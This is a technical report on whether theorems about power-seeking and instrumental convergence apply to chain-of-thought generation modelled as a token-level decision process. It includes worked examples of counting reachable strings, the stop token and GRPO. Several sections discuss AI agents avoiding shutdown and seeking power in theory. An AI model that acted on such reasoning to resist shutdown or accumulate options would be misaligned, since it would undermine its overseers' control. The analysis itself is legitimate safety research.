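# Chain-of-Thought Generation as a Deterministic Token-Level Decision Process, and What Keeping Options Open Means in It

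## The decision process and the question asked of it

In chain-of-thought generation, a language model writes out its intermediate reasoning as text before it gives an answer. Researchers who train models for this usually describe the writing as a decision process in which each small piece of text is an action and everything written so far is the state. Some theorems about power-seeking in artificial agents concern the same mathematical family of decision processes. They show that, in environments with certain symmetries, an agent does best under most goals by keeping its options open. Reasoning models show behavior that looks like a modest version of this, such as delaying an answer or pursuing two hypotheses until one fails. Whether the theorems are relevant to this behavior depends on the exact form of the decision process and on what counts as an option in it.

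### Tokens, chains of thought and outcome rewards

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Cohere's help page *Tokens* gives the example of "waterfall", which becomes two tokens, "water" and "fall". Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary, which can contain many thousands of entries, according to Microsoft's *Understanding tokens*. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating the process for each token in the response.

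In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) defined a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps. They obtained such chains just by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. With eight examples, Google's PaLM 540B model reached the best accuracy at the time on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

Later work used training to produce the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many responses, a program or a second model gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. An outcome reward arrives once, at the end, and usually depends only on the final answer. *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses the common version, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Scoring the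 reasoning step by step instead requires either a lot of human labelling or an automatic substitute for it.

The best-known case of training with outcome rewards is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the model for correct final answers and for following a simple format, without constraining the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer and came to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at alternative approaches.

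The training did not reward exploration itself. Exploration may have spread because it helps the model reach correct answers, which would make it a means to an end. The growth in response length, at least, may have another explanation. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes it mainly to the training algorithm, which spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens of a response.

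### A Markov decision process, part by part

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The aim of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

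*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines these parts for text generation, and other recent work defines them in nearly the same way. The resulting process is the token-level MDP.

| Part of the MDP | In text generation |
|---|---|
| State | The prefix: the prompt plus all tokens written so far |
| Action | One token from the vocabulary |
| Transition | The chosen token joins the end of the prefix, with certainty |
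| Reward | 0 at every step before the last; at the end, a score for the response |
| Discount factor | Usually 1, so a late reward counts in full |
| Policy | The model's probabilities for the next token |
| Episode | One response, from the prompt to the stop token or the length limit |

If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the response, the state before the third token is (x, y₁, y₂), the action is y₃, and the next state is (x, y₁, y₂, y₃).

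The arithmetic puzzle Countdown illustrates this. The player receives a target and a few whole numbers, and must combine the numbers into an expression equal to the target. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the version with three or four numbers, in which the expression must contain each number exactly once and may use addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and parentheses. One of its puzzles is to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Under a typical training prompt, such as the one in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), the model is supposed to put its working between one pair of tags and its final equation between another, so an outcome reward can be computed from the final equation alone.

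Suppose the model has begun its working with "4 ×". The state is the prompt followed by those two symbols (treating each symbol as one token, for simplicity). The model might give "7" a probability of 0.6, "9" a probability of 0.3 and all other tokens 0.1 together, so nobody can say in advance which will come next. But if the next token is "7", the new prefix always ends in "4 × 7". The process is deterministic because the current prefix and the chosen token fully determine the next prefix, even though the choice of token is uncertain. Yang and colleagues identify this as a key difference from the usual settings of reinforcement learning, where a robot's wheel may slip or an opponent may make an unexpected move.

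*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the description as exact for token-by-token generation. The model's probabilities for the next token depend on the text before it, and the state contains all of that text. A false start therefore stays in the prefix to the end. The model can write "that fails" after it, but cannot delete it.

The episode ends with a complete string, either when the model writes the stop token or, as *Hista and Numca* (2026) adds, when the string reaches the maximum length. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the stop token brings the reward and leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and which gives no further reward.

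*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes each episode in this kind of training as starting from a single prompt and ending after the model's one response. The next puzzle has its own prompt and its own reward of 1 or 0. Tokens left unused on one puzzle do not raise the limit for the next, and intermediate results do not carry over. The training algorithm changes the policy by updating the model's parameters between batches of episodes, but no action within an episode earns reward for its effect on later ones. An agent in the power-seeking literature can typically accumulate money, territory or computing power, whereas nothing stored in a prefix lasts beyond the end of the response.

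All this holds for a single response to a single prompt. When a model calls tools or converses over several turns, the text also includes replies from outside the model. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the next state is then uncertain, because the same tokens from the model may receive different replies. The deterministic description therefore covers a model that solves Countdown in a single response, but not one that searches the web while it works.

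### One action or many

Liu and colleagues also describe the same event in a second way, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. This setup is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The player looks at the situation, pulls one of many arms and collects whatever it pays, and the choice does not affect later play. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole response as a single arm.

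A response has the same probability whether one treats each token as an action or the whole response as a single action. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The return is also the same if there is no discounting and the reward comes only at the end. In practice, researchers mix the two descriptions freely. The usual method of training on human preferences assigns rewards to whole responses but optimises token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues describe as a contradiction.

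Whether an action is the whole response or a single token still matters for some purposes. Hu and colleagues prove that one popular family of training algorithms is guaranteed to converge when the whole response is one action, provided it omits a common normalisation step. They also prove that this guarantee generally fails when each token is an action.

The choice of description also matters for options. In the whole-response description, the model chooses one arm in a single step, so there is no intermediate point at which it could keep anything open. Samineni and colleagues argue that the token-level process is really a bandit problem too. If they are right, talk of preserved options would be suspect from the start. The token-level description at least has intermediate states, so one can ask what each token leaves possible.

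### The thesis behind the worry

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines an action as instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve it, and as convergently instrumental when it helps to achieve a whole range of objectives. The instrumental convergence thesis is that such actions exist and let one predict the behaviour of intelligent machines. In the standard statement of the thesis, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that attaining any of several things would raise an agent's chance of realising its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

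Keeping options open is not on the list by name, but it has become the usual example because the argument for it requires so few assumptions about the agent. Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. One leads only to outcome A, and the other leads to a room from which the agent can go on to B or C. If we know only that the agent wants exactly one of the three outcomes, the second door is right for two of the three possible goals, whatever A, B and C are. Turner and colleagues turned this kind of counting into theorems about POWER, their measure of how well an agent could do from a given state on average over many reward functions. Self-preservation is then a special case, because being shut down is, as Thorstad (2026) puts it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, an extreme way of foreclosing future options.

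In his main criticism of the thesis, Thorstad distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. He remarks that money would help him with a great deal, but he still would not rob a bank, because he values other things too. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is convergently instrumental, but doubts that it predicts much, since we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

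Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and his thesis as a whole concerns many possible goals. Training a reasoning model on Countdown involves one goal, a correct equation, which is settled when the response ends. Checking the arithmetic may well be instrumental to that goal, but it would take a separate argument to show that it is convergently instrumental, meaning useful for many different goals.

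### Three meanings of "keeping options open"

Applied to a model at work on a puzzle, the phrase can refer to at least three different things.

Keeping options open can refer to reachability, meaning which outcomes the process can still reach from the current prefix. Reachability doesn't depend on how capable the model is. One can check it without an experiment by listing or counting the possible continuations, but one must first decide what counts as an outcome. After "4 ×", the model can no longer produce a response that begins with "9 −", but it can still write "that fails, try 9 −" and finish with any equation that fits within the length limit. The power-seeking theorems are about options of this kind.

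A person who says "let me keep my options open until I know more" is usually thinking of the value of waiting. Bostrom gives the textbook measure in a footnote, defining the value of information as the expected result of the best decision made with the information, minus that of the best decision made without it. Suppose a model has two candidate equations, exactly one of which is right, and gives the likelier one a probability of 0.6. Answering at once is worth 0.6. If a check would show for certain which equation is right, answering after the check is worth 1, so waiting is worth 0.4, minus the value of any resources the check uses. Once the check is done, further waiting is worth nothing, even though the model could still write many other things.

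No outside information arrives during that wait. The puzzle fixes the correct answers at the start, and only the amount of written calculation changes. A policy that could produce a correct equation immediately would gain nothing by waiting. The value of waiting therefore depends on the reasoner's limits as well as on the process, and the way to test for it is to compare the expected reward for answering at a given prefix with the expected reward for continuing to reason.

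Finally, the range of routes that a trained model still takes can be seen only over many attempts at the same puzzle. Countdown suits this purpose because a computer can list every valid solution. Researchers can then measure solution coverage, the share of those solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of samples, before and after training. Zhou and Li found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range, but that the trained models could often still complete a neglected route when given its opening, such as "Let me try: 4 \*". The models had largely stopped starting those routes, but training had removed no strings from the process, so reachability was unchanged.

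The value of waiting and the range of routes can also vary independently. One model might start every attempt at a puzzle the same way but check its work carefully before answering, so it would benefit from the delay despite its narrow range. Another might start each attempt with a different idea and settle on it immediately, which would give it a broad range without any waiting. A count of reachable outcomes alone would not distinguish the two models.

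## Testing the power-seeking theorems on a tree of token strings

The theorems of Turner and colleagues compare the outcomes an agent can still reach after one action with those it can reach after another. For a chain of thought, one can make this comparison by hand if every response has the same length. In that case, every choice of next token leaves equally many options open, so the theorems give no reason to expect one token over another.

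### What POWER measures

Suppose we know how an environment works but not what the agent in it wants. We have only a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each reward function R, let V\*(s) be the best expected return that an agent could obtain starting from state s. Turner and colleagues then define

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

The subtraction removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front converts the total into something like a reward per step. Without it, the average would grow without limit as the discount factor γ approached 1.

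Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever. The reward there averages 1/2, so the agent's POWER is 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers has a POWER of 2/3, because the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3.

The definition of power does not refer to money, influence or other people. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

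The result also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If all the probability lies on a function that rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for claims that survive a change of distribution. They take any distribution and form all its permuted versions, in which the same rewards go to different states. For two states, they compare how many versions give the first more POWER with how many give the second more. The first state has at least as much POWER "for most" distributions if its count is never the lower one, whichever distribution one starts from. The counts can be equal, and this possibility matters a great deal for strings of tokens.

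### When one action leads to more futures

Following a policy from a state produces a pattern of visits to later states, with later visits discounted. We call this pattern a future. The theorems compare sets of futures. One set contains a relabelled copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every future in the second set into a future in the first.

| Result | What must hold | What follows for most distributions |
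|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The futures from state s contain a relabelled copy of those from state s′ | s has at least as much POWER as s′ |
| Proposition 6.9 | The futures after action a contain a relabelled copy of those after a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only through these two actions | a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ and is at least as likely to be optimal |
| Theorem 6.13 | The agent cares only about average reward in the long run, and one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, without overlapping the remaining patterns | Optimal policies are at least as likely to end in the first set as in the second |

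Each result also has a strict version, which says when the relation does not hold in reverse. This is the case if the larger set also contains a future that has no counterpart in the smaller set and that would be the single best future under some reward function. The claim about shutdown is based on Theorem 6.13. An agent that has shut down has one long-run pattern, whereas an agent that keeps running usually has many.

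An action can lead to more POWER than another and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads towards three endpoints and another towards only two of them. With uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 after the first action and 2/3 after the second. Yet the second action is optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen only where different routes lead to the same place, which the access condition in Proposition 6.9 rules out.

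### The argument on a small example

Turner and colleagues illustrate the proof with an agent at a junction. It can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down, and it can never return to the junction. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the right room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely or move between them. In the left room, it can stay at the lower spot but must leave the upper one on the step after it arrives.

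We can exchange the rewards of the two rooms, swapping the upper left spot's reward with the upper right spot's, and likewise for the lower spots and the entrances. If only the lower left spot has a reward, going left is best. After the exchange, only the lower right spot has one, so going right is best. The same happens with every reward function that favours left, because an agent in the right room can copy any path through the left room step for step. Reward functions that favour left therefore can never outnumber those that favour right.

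The pairing does not work in reverse. An example is an agent that cares about its long-run average reward and receives 0.7 at the lower left spot, 1 at the upper right spot and 0 elsewhere.

| | Best average in the left room | Best average in the right room |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.7, by staying at the lower spot | 1, by staying at the upper spot |
| After the exchange | 0.5, by visiting the upper spot every other step | 0.7, by staying at the lower spot |

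Right gets more votes than left both times, because the ability to stay at the upper spot gives it votes that left cannot match. POWER is also higher on the right. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, it is 2/3 at the lower right spot and 7/12 at the lower left spot.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows how much more often one set of outcomes can be favoured than another. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six settings, or ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, so twice as many settings favour survival. More generally, suppose each setting that favours one set of outcomes can be converted in n ways into a setting that favours another, and no two conversions give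 the same result. Then at least n times as many settings favour the second set. The theorem also covers many agents that are not optimal.

### Strings of equal length

In a small example, a model must write exactly three tokens, each either A or B, and has no stop token. There are eight complete strings, from AAA to BBB. Four begin with A and four with B.

The prefixes form a tree. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes mathematical reasoning as a decision process in which each state has a single parent and different actions lead to subtrees that share no states. It contrasts this with Atari games, whose states often form loops. A tree automatically satisfies the access condition of Proposition 6.9, since the model cannot take back its first token. The detours described above cannot occur, since only one route leads to each string.

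We can apply the theorem about long-run averages by treating each finished string as a state where the process stays, with the string's score as the reward at every step. In actual training the reward comes only once, but this does not change which string is best. Discounting does not change it either, because all the strings have the same length, so the discount shrinks every score by the same factor.

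The exchange of rewards now works in both directions. Each string that begins with A has a counterpart that begins with B and continues in the same way. AAA pairs with BAA, AAB with BAB, and so on. Suppose the best string beginning with A scores 0.9 and the best beginning with B scores 0.7. Exchanging the rewards within each pair swaps these two scores, so B becomes the better first token. A second exchange restores the original rewards. The exchange therefore matches reward functions that favour A one-to-one with those that favour B, so the same number favour each token.

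The same argument applies after any prefix, to any two tokens, and with a vocabulary of any size. It also applies when intermediate prefixes carry rewards, because one can exchange those too.

For rewards of 1 or 0, one can count the votes directly. Suppose two of the eight strings are correct. There are 28 ways to choose which two:

- in 6 of them both correct strings begin with A, so A is the only good first token;
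- in 6 of them both begin with B;
- in the remaining 16 there is one of each, so either token will do.

The theorems apply here. Each token's futures are an exact relabelled copy of the other's, so each token does at least as well as the other "for most" distributions, which amounts to a tie.

Grouping tokens unevenly can easily produce an apparent preference. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli compare the action "down" with the group of the other four actions available at the start. For an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, the group wins by at least four to one. That agent does not look ahead, so the ratio comes from the number of actions in the group, not from any options they keep open. Similarly, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "any token except *Wait*" beats *Wait* by 49,999 to 1. "Any token except *Therefore*" beats *Therefore*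 by the same ratio, so neither ratio is evidence about whether *Wait* is a better choice than *Therefore*.

### What each token costs

If the eight strings have independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the average best reward among any n of them is n/(n + 1), because the n draws divide the interval into n + 1 gaps that are equal on average. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the chance that at least one correct string remains if each string is independently correct with probability 1/8.

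| Tokens written | Strings still reachable | Average best reward | Chance that a correct string remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8/9 ≈ 0.89 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.13 |

The average best reward is also the POWER of each prefix when only long-run average reward counts. POWER falls with every token. The model can't avoid this, because it must write something and each possible next token lowers POWER by the same amount. After the first token, POWER is 4/5 whether that token was A or B.

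The choice of token still matters. A policy that is optimal for the given rewards has an expected final reward of 8/9, while one that picks its first token at random and acts optimally afterwards has an expected final reward of only 4/5. Which first token is best depends entirely on the rewards.

The vocabulary size and the rewards determine how the loss is spread over the response. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the best reward still reachable averages 0.999 when one token remains to be written, then drops to 0.5 after that token. If correct strings are very rare, most of the loss can come much earlier. In every case, the average loss at a given step is the same whichever token comes next.

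Empowerment, a different measure of control, gives the same result. It comes from information theory and measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will observe a set number of steps later. Turner and colleagues note that in a deterministic world it reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. After either A or B, the model can reach four strings in two steps, so its empowerment is two bits. Turner and colleagues criticise empowerment because the number of steps is an arbitrary choice, but in a regular tree the two tokens lead to equal empowerment for any number of steps.

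Tarsney provides a more independent check. His agents move through finite decision trees and care only about the final outcome, so their goals resemble an outcome reward more closely than a discounted sum over states does. He assumes that a randomly generated goal is as likely to assign a given value to one outcome as to another. He proves that if two branches offer the same set of prospects up to relabelling, an agent with such a goal is equally likely to choose either. Each option for the first token of the three-token string therefore has probability 1/2.

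Tarsney's doubt about whether power can always rank an agent's options does not arise in this tree. In Tarsney's example, one branch lets the agent rule out a single bad outcome, and another lets it make a single good outcome more likely. An agent content with almost anything prefers the first branch, and an agent that is hard to please prefers the second. The example depends on outcomes that the agent can influence but not guarantee. In the token tree, a policy can produce with certainty any string still reachable from the current prefix, so the number of reachable strings is enough to rank any two prefixes.

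If the outcomes are just the eight strings, then before the first token the policy has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It loses that power whichever token it generates first.

### How much a vote among reward functions can predict

A model is trained on one reward function, so it is fair to ask why it should matter which actions are optimal under most others. Thorstad makes this objection. Suppose the agent at the junction values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left room at 2 and both spots in the right room at 1. It will shut itself down. Most permutations of its values would lead it to do something else, but it acts only on its own values. Thorstad calls facts about the permutations "motivationally inert".

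The most natural reply is that the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other versions. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values and whose training is reasonably well chosen. Someone who would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her could not easily have had the opposite preference. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the permuted versions are not all equally likely in practice.

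The objection is especially strong for a puzzle such as Countdown. The actual reward gives 1 to strings that end in a correct equation. A permuted version gives 1 to the same number of strings chosen without regard to their content, almost all of them gibberish, and nobody would train a model on it. Even if a large majority of such versions favored one token, that would be weak evidence about a trained model. A tie is equally weak evidence that the model is indifferent between tokens. A model trained on Countdown may have a strong and well-founded preference for starting with "4 ×". The tie implies only that this preference must come from the actual reward or the model's probabilities at the start of training, not from the shape of the tree.

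Thorstad also questions what the theorems count. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep, and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain relabelled copies of those in either room. The theorems then favour entering it, and the danger would be easy to remove. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that means giving up the way of counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

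Token strings raise the same problem, since two responses that differ by one comma count as two outcomes. The four strings that begin with A might express four different ideas, while the four that begin with B express the same idea with different punctuation. A and B would still tie, because each leads to four outcomes.

### Why a prefix is an action history

Whether convergence appears depends on what the agent's goal can distinguish. A simple example is a machine with two buttons, left and right, and a display. The agent presses a button three times. If the agent presses left first, the display goes blank and stays blank through the other two presses. If the agent presses right first, the display shows 1, and after that it shows 0 for each left press and 1 for each right press.

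The agent's goal might rank sequences of presses, sequences of displays, or only the final display, in which the machine then remains.

| What the goal ranks | Outcomes if the first press is left | Outcomes if the first press is right | Ratio with 3 presses | Ratio with 50 presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of presses (action histories) | 4 | 4 | Tie | Tie |
| Sequences of displays (observation histories) | 1 | 4 | 4 to 1 | About 560 trillion to 1 |
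| The final display (states) | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

All three rows use the same environment. Goals over action histories produce no instrumental convergence. Goals over observation histories produce extremely strong convergence, which grows with the number of steps. Goals over states produce moderate convergence, because there are far fewer final displays than sequences of displays.

The difference arises because the blank display hides what the agent does. After a first press on the left, four sequences of presses have the same visible result. Shutdown is similar in the usual examples, since an agent that has shut down gets the same future whatever it would have done next. If the goal can depend on which of the four sequences the agent pressed, they count as four outcomes, and pressing left is at no disadvantage in the vote.

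*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes the transition in the token-level MDP as concatenation, so each state is a prefix made up of the prompt followed by all the model's actions so far, in order. Deleting the last token recovers the previous state, and repeating this leads back to the prompt.

As a result, the three rows of the table become identical. The final state is the finished string, which contains all the actions, and the sequence of observations is the series of growing prefixes, which contains the same information. With strings of three tokens and a vocabulary of two, every row would show four outcomes for each first token. For a reward drawn at random over these strings, each of the eight is equally likely to be the best response, and the optimal policies for many such rewards would show no common pattern.

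This conclusion assumes that the reward can depend on every difference between strings. If the reward depends only on the final answer, most of those differences don't affect it, which restores the kind of many-to-one relation that the blank display produces.

### Gallow's biases without chance or unequal branches

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory and reaches a more sceptical view of instrumental convergence than Turner and colleagues do. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and represents those desires by assigning each possible world a randomly drawn value. The draws are independent, every world has the same expected value, and values above that average are as likely as values equally far below it.

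In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then just as likely to prefer one as the other, however different their consequences are. Biases appear only when there are more than two acts or when one choice leads to another. Gallow finds three: Sia tends to leave less to chance, to preserve her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later.

For the bias about chance, Gallow also assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. The expected value of an act that might lead to many worlds averages over them, so it tends to be middling. The value of an act whose result is certain is more often extreme, which makes that act more likely to have the highest value when there are three or more acts. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain result scores 1, a fair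 coin toss between two worlds about 0.71, and an even chance of four worlds 0.5. The effect can be modest, as in one illustration where Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

If the chooser controls every token, this bias disappears from the token tree. Every plan, such as a plan to write ABA, produces its string with certainty and scores 1.

But a language model samples its later tokens at random, so one could instead treat them as chance events when choosing the present token. An opening that the model always continues in the same way would then score 1, and one with four equally likely continuations would score 0.5. In a choice among three or more such openings, Gallow's bias would favour the predictable one, which is nearly the opposite of keeping options open.

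The bias towards preserving desires has nothing to act on within a single response, since no token changes the reward or the model's parameters.

The bias towards having more choices is the closest to this report's subject. In Gallow's example, a game offers Sia a different prize each day. Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle such a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and keeps to it. A "sophisticated" agent works backwards, predicting what it will want at each later stage. Both will probably wait on the first day, the resolute agent because only one of its possible plans takes the first prize, and the sophisticated agent because it compares the first prize with the best of the later prizes. With five prizes whose values are independent draws from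 the same distribution, waiting is right with probability 4/5.

Gallow warns against reading this as a bias towards survival. If a safe option ended the game, but surviving each round of Russian roulette brought another choice, Sia would be more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option. She is drawn to the possibility of further choices, even when they aren't guaranteed.

In the tree of three-token strings, four plans begin with A and four with B, so the resolute agent has no reason to favour either token in advance. The sophisticated agent compares the best of four draws with the best of another four, and each is higher half the time. Except when rewards tie exactly, the two agents always choose the same string here, because nothing happens between tokens that could change which string is best.

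Gallow's example also shows why a tie requires equal branches. Sia's desires in the game can depend on her own choices as well as on the prize, so they are defined over action histories, just as a reward on whole strings is. Waiting is still favored, because taking a prize ends that branch early while waiting keeps the others open. Recording every action in the state therefore does not guarantee a tie. Each action must also leave the same number of continuations, and a stop token violates this condition because it leaves none.

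## Adding the stop token and the length limit

A real model can end its response early by writing the stop token, and this option breaks the tie between tokens. The stop token leads to exactly one complete string, while any other token usually leads to many, so the power-seeking theorems favour continuing over stopping.

### Counting the strings

Let k be the number of ordinary tokens, meaning all tokens except the stop token, and let L(r) be the number of complete strings still reachable when there is room for r more tokens. If there is no room left, the response ends where it is, so L(0) = 1. Otherwise the model can stop, which gives one string, or write any of the k ordinary tokens, each of which leaves room for r − 1 more. Therefore

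L(r) = 1 + k × L(r − 1).

If A and B are the only ordinary tokens, L(1) = 3, L(2) = 7 and L(3) = 15. A model with room for three tokens can produce 15 strings: one by stopping immediately, seven that begin with A and seven that begin with B.

If a reward function gives the 15 strings different values, the empty response has the highest value in 1/15 of its permuted versions. In the other 14/15, the model must continue to get the highest reward. If two or more strings share the highest value, continuing is always among the best choices. Continuing is therefore among the best choices for at least 14/15 of the permuted versions of any reward function. A and B still tie, because the rewards of their strings can be exchanged as before.

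Part of this 14-to-1 ratio comes from comparing a group of two tokens with one, but A alone is still favored over the stop token by seven to one. If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best reward still reachable averages 7/8 after A and 1/2 after the stop token, so A itself has more POWER.

| Room left | Strings if the model stops | Strings through each ordinary token | Share of permuted reward functions that favour continuing |
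|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1 | 7 | at least 14/15 |
| 2 tokens | 1 | 3 | at least 6/7 |
| 1 token | 1 | 1 | at least 2/3 |

In the last row, the stop token, A and B each lead to one string, so no single token has an advantage and only the grouping is left.

For a realistic case, assume 50,000 ordinary tokens and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, the limit that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) used in training in *Cliff*. L(4,096) then has 19,247 digits. If one string has the highest reward, stopping at once is best for only one in L(4,096) of the permuted reward functions. About 99.998% of the strings reach the length limit, so the best response also reaches it for nearly all permuted reward functions.

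### What the count assumes

This result has the same form as the theorem about shutdown. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) gives the intuition that an agent in an open-ended game will probably avoid ending the game, because afterwards it can no longer affect its reward. In a chain of thought, however, the model normally collects its reward by stopping.

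As before, most permuted reward functions favour gibberish, and here the best response is usually cut off at the length limit. Han and colleagues point out that real training almost always gives such responses no reward. *PAEC* (2026), which used a limit of 3,072 tokens, suggests that cutting responses off may create a selection pressure against very long ones.

If we therefore count only strings that end with the stop token, seven remain in the small example: the empty response, three that begin with A, and three that begin with B. Continuing is still optimal for at least 6/7 of permuted reward functions, so the asymmetry remains. It reverses only at the last step, where continuing can earn no reward. A reward that depends only on the final answer changes the count more, because many strings then share one outcome.

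The size of the ratio depends little on the task. Doubling the limit to 8,192 tokens roughly squares the number of strings without changing the puzzle or its solutions. Trained models also don't behave as the ratio suggests. In Han and colleagues' training, correct responses averaged about 30% of the maximum length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training with a standard algorithm made responses shrink almost to nothing, as the model learned to give short answers without reasoning. The count is correct for rewards with no structure, but it doesn't explain why trained models keep writing.

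### The argument that this is only a bandit problem

Responses often grow longer during training. Samineni and colleagues give the most sweeping explanation, which builds on their view that the token-level process is really a contextual bandit problem.

They argue that because each state is just the sequence of actions so far, writing tokens only assembles the bandit arm, with no environment that could respond to the model along the way. The algorithm also spreads the final reward evenly across the tokens, so no token gets credit based on how promising the state was when the model wrote it.

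Their main target is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm DeepSeek used. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and gives each one an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, its advantage is about +1.73 and that of each incorrect response is about −0.58. Every token in a response receives the same advantage.

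Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective. They drop the penalty for diverging from the reference model and assume that each update is too small to trigger the algorithm's limit on changes in token probabilities. The simplified objective raises the probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers that of tokens in incorrect ones. This is close to filtered fine-tuning, in which a program sorts the model's own responses into correct and incorrect and the model then trains on them directly. The remaining difference is that GRPO's weights depend on how often the model succeeds, while filtered fine-tuning gives correct and incorrect responses equal weight.

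They tested this on GSM8K and Countdown with two small Qwen-2.5 models. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved after training.

| Training method | GSM8K, 0.5B model | Countdown, 0.5B model | GSM8K, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.87 | 37.73 | 78.24 | 71.43 |
| Filtered, correct responses only | 51.71 | 44.01 | 74.98 | 53.57 |
| Filtered, incorrect responses only | 55.27 | 0.00 | 76.04 | 0.00 |
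| Filtered, both | 55.72 | 37.86 | 76.37 | 65.89 |

The filtered method with both kinds of response comes close to GRPO in three of the four columns and trails it by 5.5 points in the last. With larger models on GSM8K, the two methods scored 83.7 and 82.4 for DeepSeek-Math-7B, and 91.5 and 92.1 for Qwen3-8B. The similarity in accuracy is fairly convincing. But a method that samples fresh responses from the current model, scores them, and raises or lowers their probabilities accordingly is a simple form of reinforcement learning, so one could describe GRPO as a version of the filtered method or the filtered method as a version of GRPO.

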